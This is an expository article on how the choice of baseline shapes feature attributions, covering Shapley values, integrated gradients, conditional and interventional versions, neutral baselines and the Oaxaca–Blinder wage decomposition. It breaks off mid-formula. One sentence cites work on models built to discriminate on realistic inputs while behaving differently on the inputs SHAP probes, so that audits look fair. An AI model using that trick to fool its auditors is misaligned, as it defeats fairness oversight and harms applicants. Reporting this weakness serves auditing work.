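# How the choice of baseline shapes what attributions say about a model's behavior

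## What an attribution is and why it needs a baseline

An attribution is a set of numbers that divides a difference in a model's output among the model's inputs or internal parts. Analysts use attributions to explain, for instance, which entries on a form raised a credit score or which pixels led a network to label a photograph as a goldfinch. The difference is always between the output for the case they want to explain and the output for a baseline, which is the input, population or value they compare that case against.

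Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and the applicant asks why. She has opened several credit accounts in the past few months and carries more debt than most people the bank accepts. If we compare her with accepted applicants, both the accounts and the debt count against her. If we compare her with everyone who applied, many of whom owe just as much, only the accounts do. If we compare her application with one the bank approved last year, when she had the same debt, only what has changed since then can explain the rejection, such as the new accounts and a move to another city. All three answers are correct, but each explains the rejection relative to a different comparison.

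Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, worked through a case of this kind with data from Lending Club, an online lender. Their model predicts from five features whether a borrower will default. They picked a high-income borrower with a risk score of 0.28, whom the model would reject if the lender accepted 15% of applications. The average score was 0.14 over all applications and 0.05 over the accepted ones, so the gap to explain is 0.14 in the first comparison and 0.23 in the second. They divided each gap among the features as follows (the sums are slightly off because of rounding).

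| Feature | Against all applications | Against accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The last three features look irrelevant to the rejection when the baseline is all applications, but they account for about a third of the total when the baseline is accepted applications. Sampling error is too small to explain this difference, since the 95% confidence intervals were at most ±0.0007. The recently opened accounts rank first with both baselines.

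A baseline makes a contrastive question precise. Such a question has the form "why this output rather than that one?", as in "Why this score rather than the scores of accepted applicants?" In the Lending Club case, the baseline is a reference distribution, which is a population of inputs, and the analyst averages the comparison over its members. Merrick and Taly want the person asking the question to choose the baseline deliberately rather than treat it as a technical detail of the method. In their example, a student who wonders why grading software gave them a B+ should get a comparison with the submissions that earned an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all submissions.

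Apart from rounding, the columns of the table add up to the borrower's score minus the average score of the comparison group. Attributions that sum to the output minus the baseline output satisfy completeness, which game theorists call efficiency.

### Two ways to divide the difference

Two formulas recur throughout the literature. In both, f is the model, x is the input to explain, and x′ is a single baseline input.

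The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it shares out a cost among the players who incur it together. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the version with a single baseline Baseline Shapley. Start from x′, switch its features one at a time to the values they have in x, and write down how far the output moves at each switch. Since the order can matter, repeat this for every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all of them:

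φᵢ = Σ (|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here φᵢ is the attribution to feature i and n is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their values from x and all the others have their values from x′. The second bracket is therefore the change in output from switching feature i after the features in S have switched. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of the n! orders in which the features can switch that put exactly the features in S before i.

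Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, replaces the switches with a smooth movement from x′ to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The values of feature i in the input and in the baseline are xᵢ and x′ᵢ. As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. At each point the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output changes as feature i changes, and the integral adds these gradients up. The gradient at x alone can miss changes in the output between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, on the flat stretch, the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 there and 0 at the baseline x′ = 0.

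Both methods divide the same quantity, f(x) − f(x′). For the Shapley value, any one order of switching takes the output from f(x′) to f(x), so the changes at each step add up to that difference. Averaging over orders does not change the total. For integrated gradients, the attributions add up to the same difference by the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the line from x′ to x.

A second consequence is that a feature with the same value in x and x′ gets zero attribution. Switching it leaves the input unchanged, so every v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is zero, and in the other formula the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero.

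Suppose a two-feature model approves a loan only when the applicant has both a steady income (x₁ = 1) and a clean repayment record (x₂ = 1), so that f = x₁·x₂, and suppose the applicant has both. The first baseline is (0, 0), an applicant with neither. If income switches from 0 to 1 first, the output stays at 0, and switching the record then raises it to 1, so the record gets the full 1. In the other order, income gets the full 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature an attribution of 1/2.

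The baseline (1, 0) represents somebody with a steady income and a poor record. Income is already at 1, so it never contributes, and the record moves the output from 0 to 1 in either order. The attributions are therefore (0, 1). Integrated gradients gives the same attributions for both baselines. On the line from (0, 0), the gradient for x₁ equals x₂, which is α, and α integrates to 1/2. On the line from (1, 0), the gradient for x₂ equals x₁, which is 1 throughout.

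Both pairs are correct for the same model and the same applicant, and each sums to 1. The first explains why she gets the loan when somebody with neither qualification does not, and the second explains why she gets it when somebody with the same income does not. If the reference distribution is half one baseline and half the other, the attributions are the average of the two pairs, (1/4, 3/4). Merrick and Taly prove that the attributions for a reference distribution are the average of the attributions for its members.

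The two formulas can disagree even when they share a baseline. If f is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), then integrated gradients credits x₁ with the whole change in f and the Shapley value credits each feature with half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

Sundararajan and colleagues hoped for something close to a single neutral baseline. They argue that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it, and that most deep networks have a natural input that can represent this absence. For image recognition, they suggest an all-black picture. If the model's output for that picture is near zero, a reader can ignore the baseline and treat the attributions as shares of the output for the input being explained.

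*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article on image classifiers, shows that with a black baseline, black pixels get no credit even where they make up the object in the picture. The article also describes a hypothetical patient whose blood sugar level is zero, which would be fatal, and whom a model rates as high-risk. Against an all-zeros baseline, blood sugar gets an attribution of exactly zero. If the baseline is the average person instead, the same problem affects average values. In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a person of average height and weight gets an attribution of zero for both features.

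### Why this rather than that

Philosophers noticed the same dependence in ordinary talk about causes. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, used the term causal field for the range of cases being compared. A cause has to distinguish the cases in the field where the effect occurs from those where it does not. One of his examples is a man with skin cancer. If we ask why he developed it now and not earlier, the field is his own life, and exposure to radiation may be the cause. If we ask why he developed it when other men who were exposed to radiation did not, the field is the exposed men, and radiation cannot be the cause because all of them had it. Something in his constitution may be. This is the zero rule from the formulas, which says that what the case shares with the baseline cannot account for a difference between them. Mackie thought it generally arbitrary whether a given feature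 counts as part of the field or as a possible cause, but insisted that it cannot be both at once.

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Lipton made the contrast part of the question. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India has a famine rather than another country that also had a drought; a failure to stock food reserves might explain that. On his account, a good answer typically cites a cause that is present in one case and has no counterpart in the other. He conceded that two real cases seldom differ in a single cause, and left open what to do when they differ in several. Attribution formulas are built for that situation, and they assign a number to every difference. Lipton also remarked that the ideal experiment would compare an instance with itself, changed in the relevant respect. Nobody can do this with a country or a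 patient, but it can be done with a model by running it once more with the change made.

Most people who ask "why?" never state the contrast they have in mind. Merrick and Taly draw on work in cognitive psychology which holds that people explain a surprising outcome by comparing it with a normal one, so the listener has to guess which norm the speaker means. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* (2026) reviews experiments showing that norms also affect which cause people single out. In one story, office staff are allowed to take pens from a secretary's desk but faculty are not. A staff member and a professor both take pens, and the secretary is left unable to write down an important message. Participants rate the professor's act as the stronger cause, although both acts contributed. When either of two events would have been enough to produce the outcome by itself, the pattern reverses,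 and people rate the more normal event as the stronger cause.

The philosopher David Lewis dismissed this kind of selection among causes as "invidious discrimination". Woodward replies that the choices follow regular patterns and often serve a purpose, such as finding the best place to intervene. He also separates them from the question of which factors were causally relevant at all. The same distinction applies to attributions. The model alone determines whether its output ever responds to a feature, but how much credit the feature gets in a particular case also depends on the comparison.

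A default baseline is therefore also a norm, sometimes an odd one. Many tools compare a prediction with the model's average output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) interprets the resulting attributions as answers to "why f(x) rather than the average of f?" and points out that there may be no possible input that produces the average output. For example, a model that scores nearly everyone close to 0 or close to 1 can have an average of 0.5, a score that nobody who knew the model would expect.

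### Causes of an output and causes in the world

An attribution of this kind describes what moves the model's output. In the Lending Club example, recently opened accounts raised the risk score, but this doesn't show that opening accounts makes people default. It may, or people already in trouble may open more accounts, and the model could give the same score in both cases. Changing one field on a form also differs from changing the applicant's actual circumstances, because a real pay rise would also alter her debt-to-income ratio and perhaps her credit score a few months later.

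An attribution does not show how to change an input to get a better output, even from the model itself. Kumar and colleagues give the function f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with x drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the attribution to x is +2. That output is the maximum, so any change to x would lower it. But because the attribution is positive and 1 is above average, the person might conclude that a higher x would raise the output further.

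Conversely, a model may never read an applicant's race but still read a postcode that stands in for it, as in redlining. Whether race should then receive any credit depends on how a method treats absent features, and researchers disagree about this. Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a reference distribution. Reading the results as causal effects requires assumptions about how the data came about, and studies rarely state them.

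Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients corresponds to a rule economists developed in the 1970s for sharing the cost of a project among its participants, with the baseline fixed at zero. Zero makes sense there because a participant can demand nothing. A baseline is harder to choose for wages, because a worker with no schooling, experience, age or occupation cannot exist. To split the wage gap between men and women, an economist takes the average characteristics of one group, applies the pay rule estimated for the other, and records how the predicted wage changes. This again swaps parts of one case into another, and the result can depend on whose pay rule the economist uses. The standard method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, has had this problem since the 1970s.

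## What mathematics settles about baselines and what it leaves open

Researchers often cite a uniqueness theorem as a reason to prefer Shapley values to other attributions. Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of sharing a payoff among players meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole payoff (completeness). A player who never changes the payoff gets nothing (the dummy condition), and two players who always contribute equally get equal shares (symmetry). If we add the payoffs of two games, each player's share of the total is the sum of that player's shares in the two games (linearity).

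The theorem starts from a game, which is a table listing the payoff v(S) for every set S of players. When participants share the cost of a project, the problem determines the table, because one can work out what the project would cost for any subset of them. A model has no such table because it needs a value for every feature, so the analyst must decide what to enter for the features outside S. That decision is the choice of baseline. Each baseline produces its own game, and the theorem picks out one set of attributions for each game, but its four conditions do not compare one game with another. Sundararajan and Najmi list several methods that all use the Shapley value but give very different results for the same prediction, and they conclude that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

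They also proved a theorem of their own that applies directly to a model f, an input x and a baseline x′. Apart from minor technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies dummy, symmetry, linearity and two further requirements. The first is that attributions must not depend on a feature's units or zero point, so a temperature gets the same credit in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. The second is that if increasing a feature can never lower the output, increasing it must not lower its attribution. If we replace this second requirement with proportionality, integrated gradients is the only method that qualifies. Proportionality requires credit to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero.

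For f = (x₁ + x₂)³, moving from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (5, 1) raises the output from 0 to 216. Integrated gradients assigns 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, a 5:1 ratio that matches the inputs, while the Shapley value assigns 170 and 46. Someone with a firm view on whether credit should be proportional to the inputs here can therefore use mathematics to choose between the formulas. But both theorems take the baseline x′ as given. Sundararajan and Najmi treat the baseline as a way to specify the context of the question. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a baseline that shares her age and anything else she cannot change, so that all the credit goes to features she can change. They concede that choosing a baseline is extra work and that sometimes no baseline is more compelling than another, in which case one can average over many.

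### Averaging over a population

Merrick and Taly's result that an attribution against a population is the average of the attributions against its members takes only a few lines to prove. Let v_r(S) be the v(S) of the Shapley formula when the baseline is a single reference input r. For a population, v(S) is the average of v_r(S) over its members, which we can write as E[v_r(S)]. The weights in the formula, w(S), do not depend on r. Therefore

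φᵢ(v) = Σ w(S) · E[v_r(S ∪ {i}) − v_r(S)] = E[Σ w(S) · (v_r(S ∪ {i}) − v_r(S))] = E[φᵢ(v_r)]

The middle step holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

The attribution against a population of baselines is the average of the attributions against its members, so a feature the model ignores gets zero against any population because it gets zero against every member. An analyst who samples N members can also give the result an ordinary 95% confidence interval, which is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by √N.

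Large values with opposite signs can cancel out in this average, as in any other. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict hourly bike rentals from the hour, the temperature, the humidity, the season and whether it was a working day. For 9 p.m. on a day in May 2012, the model predicted 210 rentals, compared with an average of 151. Temperature got an attribution of 47 and the hour only 3, even though the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with a single reference. Merrick and Taly then grouped the references by the attributions they produced. One group, with 28% of the references, had an average prediction of 28 rentals, and compared with this group the hour's attribution was +140. Compared with another group, with about 10% of the references and an average prediction of 375 rentals, it was −247. The signs presumably differ because 9 p.m.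 is busier than the middle of the night but quieter than rush hour.

A larger sample makes the average more precise, but the average still describes few of the comparisons. With 100 references, the estimate for the hour was −10, with a confidence interval from −36 to 15. The full test set narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1. Merrick and Taly advise analysts to look at the spread before reporting a mean.

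### A model that hires only men

Merrick and Taly's hiring example shows how much attributions depend on the population. A moving company scores applicants with a model that has two input features: whether the applicant is a man and whether the applicant lifts well. In the applicant pool, 10% are women, none of whom lift well; 40% are men who do not lift well; and 50% are men who do. The model gives every man a score of 1 and every woman a score of 0. A man who lifts well gets a 1, and we want to divide the credit between his sex and his lifting.

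Suppose the reference distribution is the applicant pool. Another man has the same score, so compared with him both features get zero. Compared with a woman, his sex accounts for the full difference of 1. Women are 10% of the pool, so on average sex gets 0.10 and lifting gets 0. If the reference distribution is uniform, with all four combinations of the two features equally likely, half of the references are women and sex gets 0.50. If the references are all women, sex gets 1.00. The model decides by sex alone in each case, but the attribution to sex is small with the applicant pool as the baseline because the pool contains few women.

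The conditional version instead computes v(S) by averaging the model's output over the members of the pool who share the applicant's values for the features in S. When S is empty, that means everyone, and the average is 0.9. When S contains only sex, it means the men, whose average is 1. When S contains only lifting, it means the good lifters, who are all men, so the average is again 1, as it is when S contains both features. Whichever feature enters first raises the average from 0.9 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.05, even though the model never uses lifting.

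Merrick and Taly also scored the same man with a second model, which recommends only men who lift well. The table shows the attributions for both models, including those computed by drawing each feature separately from the pool, which ignores the link between sex and lifting.

| How absent features get their values | Men only: sex | Men only: lifting | Men who lift well: sex | Men who lift well: lifting |
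|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Applicant pool | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Pool, each feature drawn separately | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The second model treats its two features identically, and the applicant has the value 1 for both, yet only the uniform version gives them equal credit. Against the applicant pool, lifting gets nine times as much credit as sex, because being a man hardly distinguishes him from the other applicants. Sundararajan and Najmi call such results a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the results make sense because a value far from its average contributes more to an unusual output, and a value equal to its average contributes nothing. That seems right if the question is why the output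 differs from the average, but it also means the numbers cannot measure how heavily the model relies on each feature.

The uniform version also has a drawback. It gives women who lift well as much weight as men who lift well, even though there are no such women. That may be harmless with two yes-or-no features, but with many features a uniform distribution can consist mostly of cases that would never occur in practice.

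### Conditional and interventional versions

Researchers call the alternative to the conditional version "interventional", because it overwrites some fields and leaves the others alone. If X is a random member of the population, the two definitions are:

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X), given that X matches x on the features in S]

interventional: v(S) = E[f(the features in S from x, the rest from X)]

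The interventional and conditional versions of Shapley values agree when the features are statistically independent and generally differ otherwise, as Sarpong and Commey note. Merrick and Taly's averaging result covers only the interventional version, because in the conditional version the comparison group shrinks as features enter, leaving no fixed population to average over.

Lundberg and Lee used the conditional definition in 2017 when they introduced SHAP, now a widely used method and software package. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so they approximated them with interventional ones, and other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional average was the right quantity to begin with. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. The characteristics may influence one another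 in unknown ways, but the entered numbers cause the output, and anyone can change one of them without changing the others. The interventional version computes the average result of such a change, without requiring us to know how the characteristics are related.

The conditional version measures how much we learn about the output when we learn the value of a feature. If all we know about an applicant is that he lifts well, we can predict that the men-only model will recommend him. Kumar and colleagues point out that some auditors want this measure. If a postcode stands in for race, as in redlining, the interventional version gives race no credit. They cite Adler and colleagues, who hold that a feature can have influence through other features that carry the same information.

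Another argument for the conditional version is that it keeps inputs realistic. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) summarizes the position of Frye and colleagues and of Aas and colleagues that explanations should stay close to the data and respect the links between features, even though this means estimating complicated conditional distributions. The interventional version combines feature values from different cases, which can produce an impossible input. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the other two. Replacing the third while keeping the others almost certainly produces an input that breaks this rule. The model never saw such an input in training, so its output there may be arbitrary, but it still enters the attribution. Kumar and colleagues also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that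 discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that SHAP's interventional approximation uses, so that the explanations look fair.

The hiring example shows why neither version is better in every case. A third model recommends anyone who lifts well and never reads the applicant's sex. No woman in the pool lifts well, so this model's scores for the applicants match those of the model that recommends men who lift well. The conditional version uses only the scores of real applicants, so it gives identical attributions for both models: 0.028 to sex and 0.472 to lifting. The interventional version gives sex 0.05 in the model that requires a man and 0 in the model that ignores sex. Its attributions differ only because it also runs the models on a woman who lifts well, whom the data do not contain. The difference between the models will matter a great deal if such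 a woman applies next year. In other cases, an input missing from the data can never occur, and the model's output for it doesn't matter.

The conditional version also has practical problems. A model with d features requires 2^d conditional averages, which is over a million when d is 20, and real data are often too sparse to estimate them. Sundararajan and Najmi describe an extreme case in which no two people have the same value for any feature. Whichever feature enters first then narrows the comparison group to the person being explained and gets the entire difference, so after averaging over orders every feature gets the same attribution, whatever the model does. They found nearly this result in data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version also assigned nonzero attributions to the other seven, and a tiny amount of noise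 in the data made all ten attributions identical. Grouping similar patients helps, but then the results depend on how similar they have to be.

Kumar and colleagues add that conditional attributions depend on which columns the analyst lists as features. Suppose the moving company's records contain the lifting result twice. Whichever of the three columns enters first raises the average from 0.9 to 1, so each gets a third of the increase, or 0.033. The duplicate lowers the share for sex from 0.05 to 0.033, even though the men-only model ignores the lifting result. Two auditors who list different columns could therefore report different numbers for the same sensitive feature in the same model.

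Another approach uses knowledge of how features affect one another in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) sets features to their values one at a time and counts indirect effects as well as direct ones. If more education raises income, for example, education can get credit for what the model does with income. This requires a causal model of the applicants in addition to the scoring model. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, compares all three approaches and concludes that none is better in general, since "each is the right answer to a different question". One can vary the inputs independently to find out what a scoring program does with them, but one has to allow for the consequences of a change when advising a person on what to change in her life.

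For an audit of what a model computes, Janzing and colleagues have the stronger case, because a conditional attribution cannot establish that the model uses a feature. Their argument settles how to fill in absent features for that purpose but leaves open which population should supply the values. In the hiring example, that choice moved the attribution to sex from 0.10 to 1.00.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

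Even with a fixed baseline, people often use attributions to infer what would happen if a feature changed a little, which the formulas do not address. In a study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that the criteria had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences are unreliable for a large class of methods and models.

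Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to know how a model's output behaves when one feature varies within some distance of its current value. The user sees only the attributions and has to choose between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. They judge any decision rule by its worst case over all the models that fit each hypothesis. A coin flip is right half the time under either hypothesis, and the theorem shows that no rule based on the attributions can guarantee better.

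The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. The theorem also assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the range of values the user is asking about, as a single training example or an all-black picture usually does. Finally, it assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior inside that range with many different behaviors outside it, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

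The reason the result holds is easiest to see in a model that is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. By linearity, we can consider one feature and its function g alone. By completeness, the attribution must then be g at the current value minus the average of g over the baseline. This difference doesn't show whether g is rising or falling at the current value. With a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1, the functions g(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both give an attribution of 1, but at x = 1 the first is rising and the second is falling. The function g(x) = x² − x gives an attribution of 0, although it is rising at x = 1.

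A similar problem arises when a model multiplies its features. Kumar and colleagues show that if the features are independent and each averages zero, then with the population as the baseline, every feature gets an equal share of the output regardless of its value. For two features with the values 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5, even though adding 1 to the smaller value would raise the output by 10 and adding 1 to the larger would raise it by only 0.1.

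A better baseline does not help, because the theorem holds for any baseline with some weight outside the range in question. If the baseline lies entirely within that range, the theorem's assumption fails, but the analyst is then close to testing the change directly.

Despite the theorem, most attribution methods correctly identify the behavior of linear models. The gradient at the input is also reliable for very small changes, although complete and linear methods are not. A user who wants to know whether a higher credit score would change a decision can enter the higher score and check the decision, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated querying. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that attributions mislead about every trained model. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for a distribution of polynomial models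 and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from attributions. An attribution can correctly divide the difference between two outputs and still be useless for predicting a third. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once, but that is a different claim. Completeness and linearity are compatible, since SHAP and integrated gradients each satisfy both.

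### The search for a neutral baseline

Many researchers have hoped to avoid choosing a baseline by finding one that contains no information. The simplest candidate is an input of all zeros, but zero often means something, as with black pixels or a blood sugar level of zero. Another candidate is the average input, but the model's output for the average input can differ from its average output. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) gives the example f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The output for the average input, (0, 0), is 1, but the average output is 2. An analyst who wants to explain departures from the average output but uses the average input as the baseline will divide the output's difference from 1 among the features, instead of its difference from 2.

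Recent proposals therefore define neutrality by the output. Hentschel describes a 2021 method by Izzo and colleagues that places the baseline on the decision boundary, where a classifier is undecided. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) follows Tan and colleagues in defining "no information" as maximum entropy, where the model gives every class the same probability. Its method changes the input step by step to move the model's prediction toward this uniform distribution, and adds up gradients along the way. The attributions sum to the difference between the original output and the output at the end of the path, where the prediction may still not be uniform. Hentschel prefers the model's average prediction, since this is what one would predict for a case without knowing anything about it.

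Under these definitions, the same features can be said to raise a prediction or to lower it. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and a model whose average prediction matches that rate predicts a 20% risk for one patient. Compared with the average prediction, her features raised her risk by 19 percentage points. Compared with the 50% at which a two-way classifier would be undecided, they lowered it by 30 points. If doctors order further tests above 10%, her features raised her risk by 10 points compared with that threshold. A doctor, a patient and an engineer might each have a good reason to treat a different one of these baselines as neutral.

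Using the average prediction as the baseline leaves open which average to use. Hentschel justifies it as the best constant prediction, but which constant is best depends on how one scores errors. The mean minimizes squared errors and the median minimizes absolute errors, and the two can differ widely for a skewed quantity such as income. For classifiers, Hentschel's two July 2026 papers use different neutral points. The paper on Shapley values averages the model's raw scores, which are on a logarithmic scale, while *Canonical Integrated Gradients* starts from the overall class probabilities. If a model gives half of all patients a risk of 50% and the other half a risk of 1%, averaging the probabilities gives a neutral risk of 25.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 9%.

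Even when everyone agrees on which output is neutral, many inputs produce it. Izzo and colleagues construct a single artificial input, which may not resemble any real case. Hentschel instead uses a reference distribution of real cases whose predictions are close to neutral. In the two-feature example, the choice among these references changes the attributions considerably. The table shows the attributions averaged over many cases.

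| Reference | Average output of the reference | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average input | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| One artificial input with a neutral output | 2.00 | 1.68 | −1.62 |
| 100 cases drawn at random | 2.17 | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| 101 real cases with nearly neutral outputs | 2.00 | 0.62 | −0.56 |

The artificial input and the 101 real cases have the same average output, so attributions against either add up to the same total, but they divide it very differently between the features. The whole population also has an average output of 2, and against it both features have an average attribution of zero. Hentschel shows the general point in *Canonical Integrated Gradients* that every reference with a neutral average explains the same gap, and the choice of reference determines how much of it each feature receives.

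Using real cases with neutral predictions as references ensures that each reference is a genuine input, and it requires no model of how the features are distributed. The proposed selection also gives the same answer every time for a given model, dataset and sample size, which removes the arbitrary variation that comes from random sampling. In a test with a network that recognizes handwritten digits, Hentschel found that two random samples of 100 reference images agreed on average on about 92% of the ten most important pixels.

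A repeatable answer can still depend on the data at hand. For the same two-feature function, *Canonical Integrated Gradients* reports averages of 0.44 and −0.44, where the 101 cases gave 0.62 and −0.56. The gap comes from the references, not the methods, because integrated gradients and the Shapley value coincide when a function is a sum of two separate parts. The smaller figures come from a weighted sample equivalent to about 88,000 cases. Hentschel acknowledges that the selection does not remove uncertainty about the training data or the fitted model. The selection may also find few suitable references, since a model that scores nearly everyone close to 0 or 1 has few real cases near its average. Even with real references, the interventional version mixes their features with those of the case being explained, so it can still produce unrealistic inputs.

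Defining neutrality by the output settles the total that the attributions must add up to. The analyst still has to choose the neutral output and the inputs that represent it. Martino and Tschiatschek accept that their uniform reference is one option among several, and suggest that a tie between two classes would suit some questions better. Hentschel calls the average prediction canonical because other baselines bring in additional information, but agrees that other questions call for other references. The analyst must also choose which population to average over. In one of Hentschel's examples, a newborn girl's predicted adult height can be compared with the average for girls rather than for all children, in which case her sex receives no attribution.

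## How economists split a gap between two groups

Economists who study pay gaps also have to choose a baseline. An attribution for a loan applicant compares two inputs to the same model. But when men earn more than women on average, the two groups may differ in characteristics such as education and experience, and employers may also pay them differently for the same characteristics, as if each group had its own model. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published in separate papers in 1973, splits the gap in average wages into two parts. The explained part is the share it assigns to differences in measured characteristics, and the unexplained part is the share it assigns to differences in how employers reward the same characteristics.

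### From two regressions to two parts

The analyst first fits a separate regression for each group to estimate how wages depend on characteristics. If experience is the only characteristic, this gives one line for men, with intercept a_m and slope b_m, and another for women, with intercept a_w and slope b_w. A regression line always passes through the averages of its group. If X_m and X_w are the groups' average years of experience, men's average wage is therefore a_m + b_m·X_m, and women's is a_w + b_w·X_w. Subtract the second from the first, then add and subtract b_m·X_w:

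gap = b_m·(X_m − X_w) + [(a_m − a_w) + (b_m − b_w)·X_w]

The first term is the explained part, the difference in experience valued at the men's rate. The expression in square brackets is the unexplained part, the average raise women would get if their employer applied the men's pay rule to them. Each additional characteristic adds a term to both parts.

Suppose men at a company earn $10 an hour plus $2 for each year of experience, and they average 10 years. Women earn $12 plus $1 for each year, and they average 6 years. Men therefore average $30 an hour and women $18, a gap of $12. Men have four more years of experience, which at the men's rate of $2 a year explains $8 of the gap. The other $4 is unexplained. It is the difference between the $22 that women with six years of experience would earn under the men's pay rule and the $18 they actually earn.

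But we could just as well have added and subtracted b_w·X_m. The four extra years are then worth $1 each and explain $4 of the gap. The other $8 is unexplained, because men with ten years of experience would earn $22 instead of $30 under the women's rule. This choice reduces the explained share of the gap from two thirds to one third.

An analyst values the difference in characteristics using reference coefficients, which stand for treatment without discrimination. The result depends on whose coefficients serve as the reference, which Oaxaca called an index number problem in his 1973 paper. Price statisticians have a similar difficulty when they can value a basket of goods at either old or new prices.

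The two answers also correspond to two orders of switching the women's pay rule and experience to the men's. If the pay rule switches first, the women's average wage rises from $18 to $22, and switching experience then adds the $8 explained using men's coefficients. If experience switches first, it adds only $4, and the pay rule then adds $8. Some analysts report three parts instead: $4 for experience at the women's rate, $4 for the pay rule at the women's experience, and $4 for the interaction between them, which neither switch produces alone. The interaction equals the difference between the two explained parts. It is a third of the gap here, but it can be small in practice. Using Swiss survey data from 1998, Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, found an interaction of 0.006 in a gap of 0.173. Those figures are differences in the logarithm of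 wages, which most of these studies use. Small log differences are close to percentage differences.

Many researchers interpret the unexplained part of the gap as a measure of discrimination. Jann warns that it also includes the effects of any relevant characteristic missing from the data. Even if a difference in experience explains some of the gap, that difference may itself be unfair.

### Kitagawa's version

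The sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a similar method in 1955 for rates such as death rates. A town can have a high death rate because its residents are old or because they die more often than people of the same age elsewhere. Suppose 40% of the people in town A are over 65, and 5% of them die each year. In town B, 20% are over 65, and 4% of them die each year. Among younger people, 1% die each year in both towns. The overall death rate is then 2.6% in town A and 1.6% in town B.

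Kitagawa weighted the difference in age by the average of the two towns' death rates for each age group. Town A's share of old people is 20 percentage points higher than town B's, and its share of young people is 20 points lower. The death rate averages 4.5% for the old and 1% for the young, so the difference in age accounts for 0.2 × 4.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.7 points of the gap. The death rate among the old is 1 point higher in town A, and old people make up an average of 30% of the two towns' populations, so the difference in death rates accounts for the other 0.3 points.

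Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) show in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. The two methods give the same result when the outcome is yes or no, all characteristics are categories, and the analyst fits ordinary linear regressions. A regression on age groups then reproduces each group's death rate, so the rates are the coefficients. Averaging the two towns' rates, as Kitagawa does, is also a choice of reference coefficients. Age would account for 0.6 points with town B's rates as the reference and 0.8 points with town A's.

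### Which pay rule would be free of discrimination?

Any pay rule can serve as the reference. In lecture notes on the method, Oaxaca (2009), in *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions*, jokes that one can quickly narrow down the possibilities "to an infinite number". If the reference rule has intercept a* and slope b*, the general formula is

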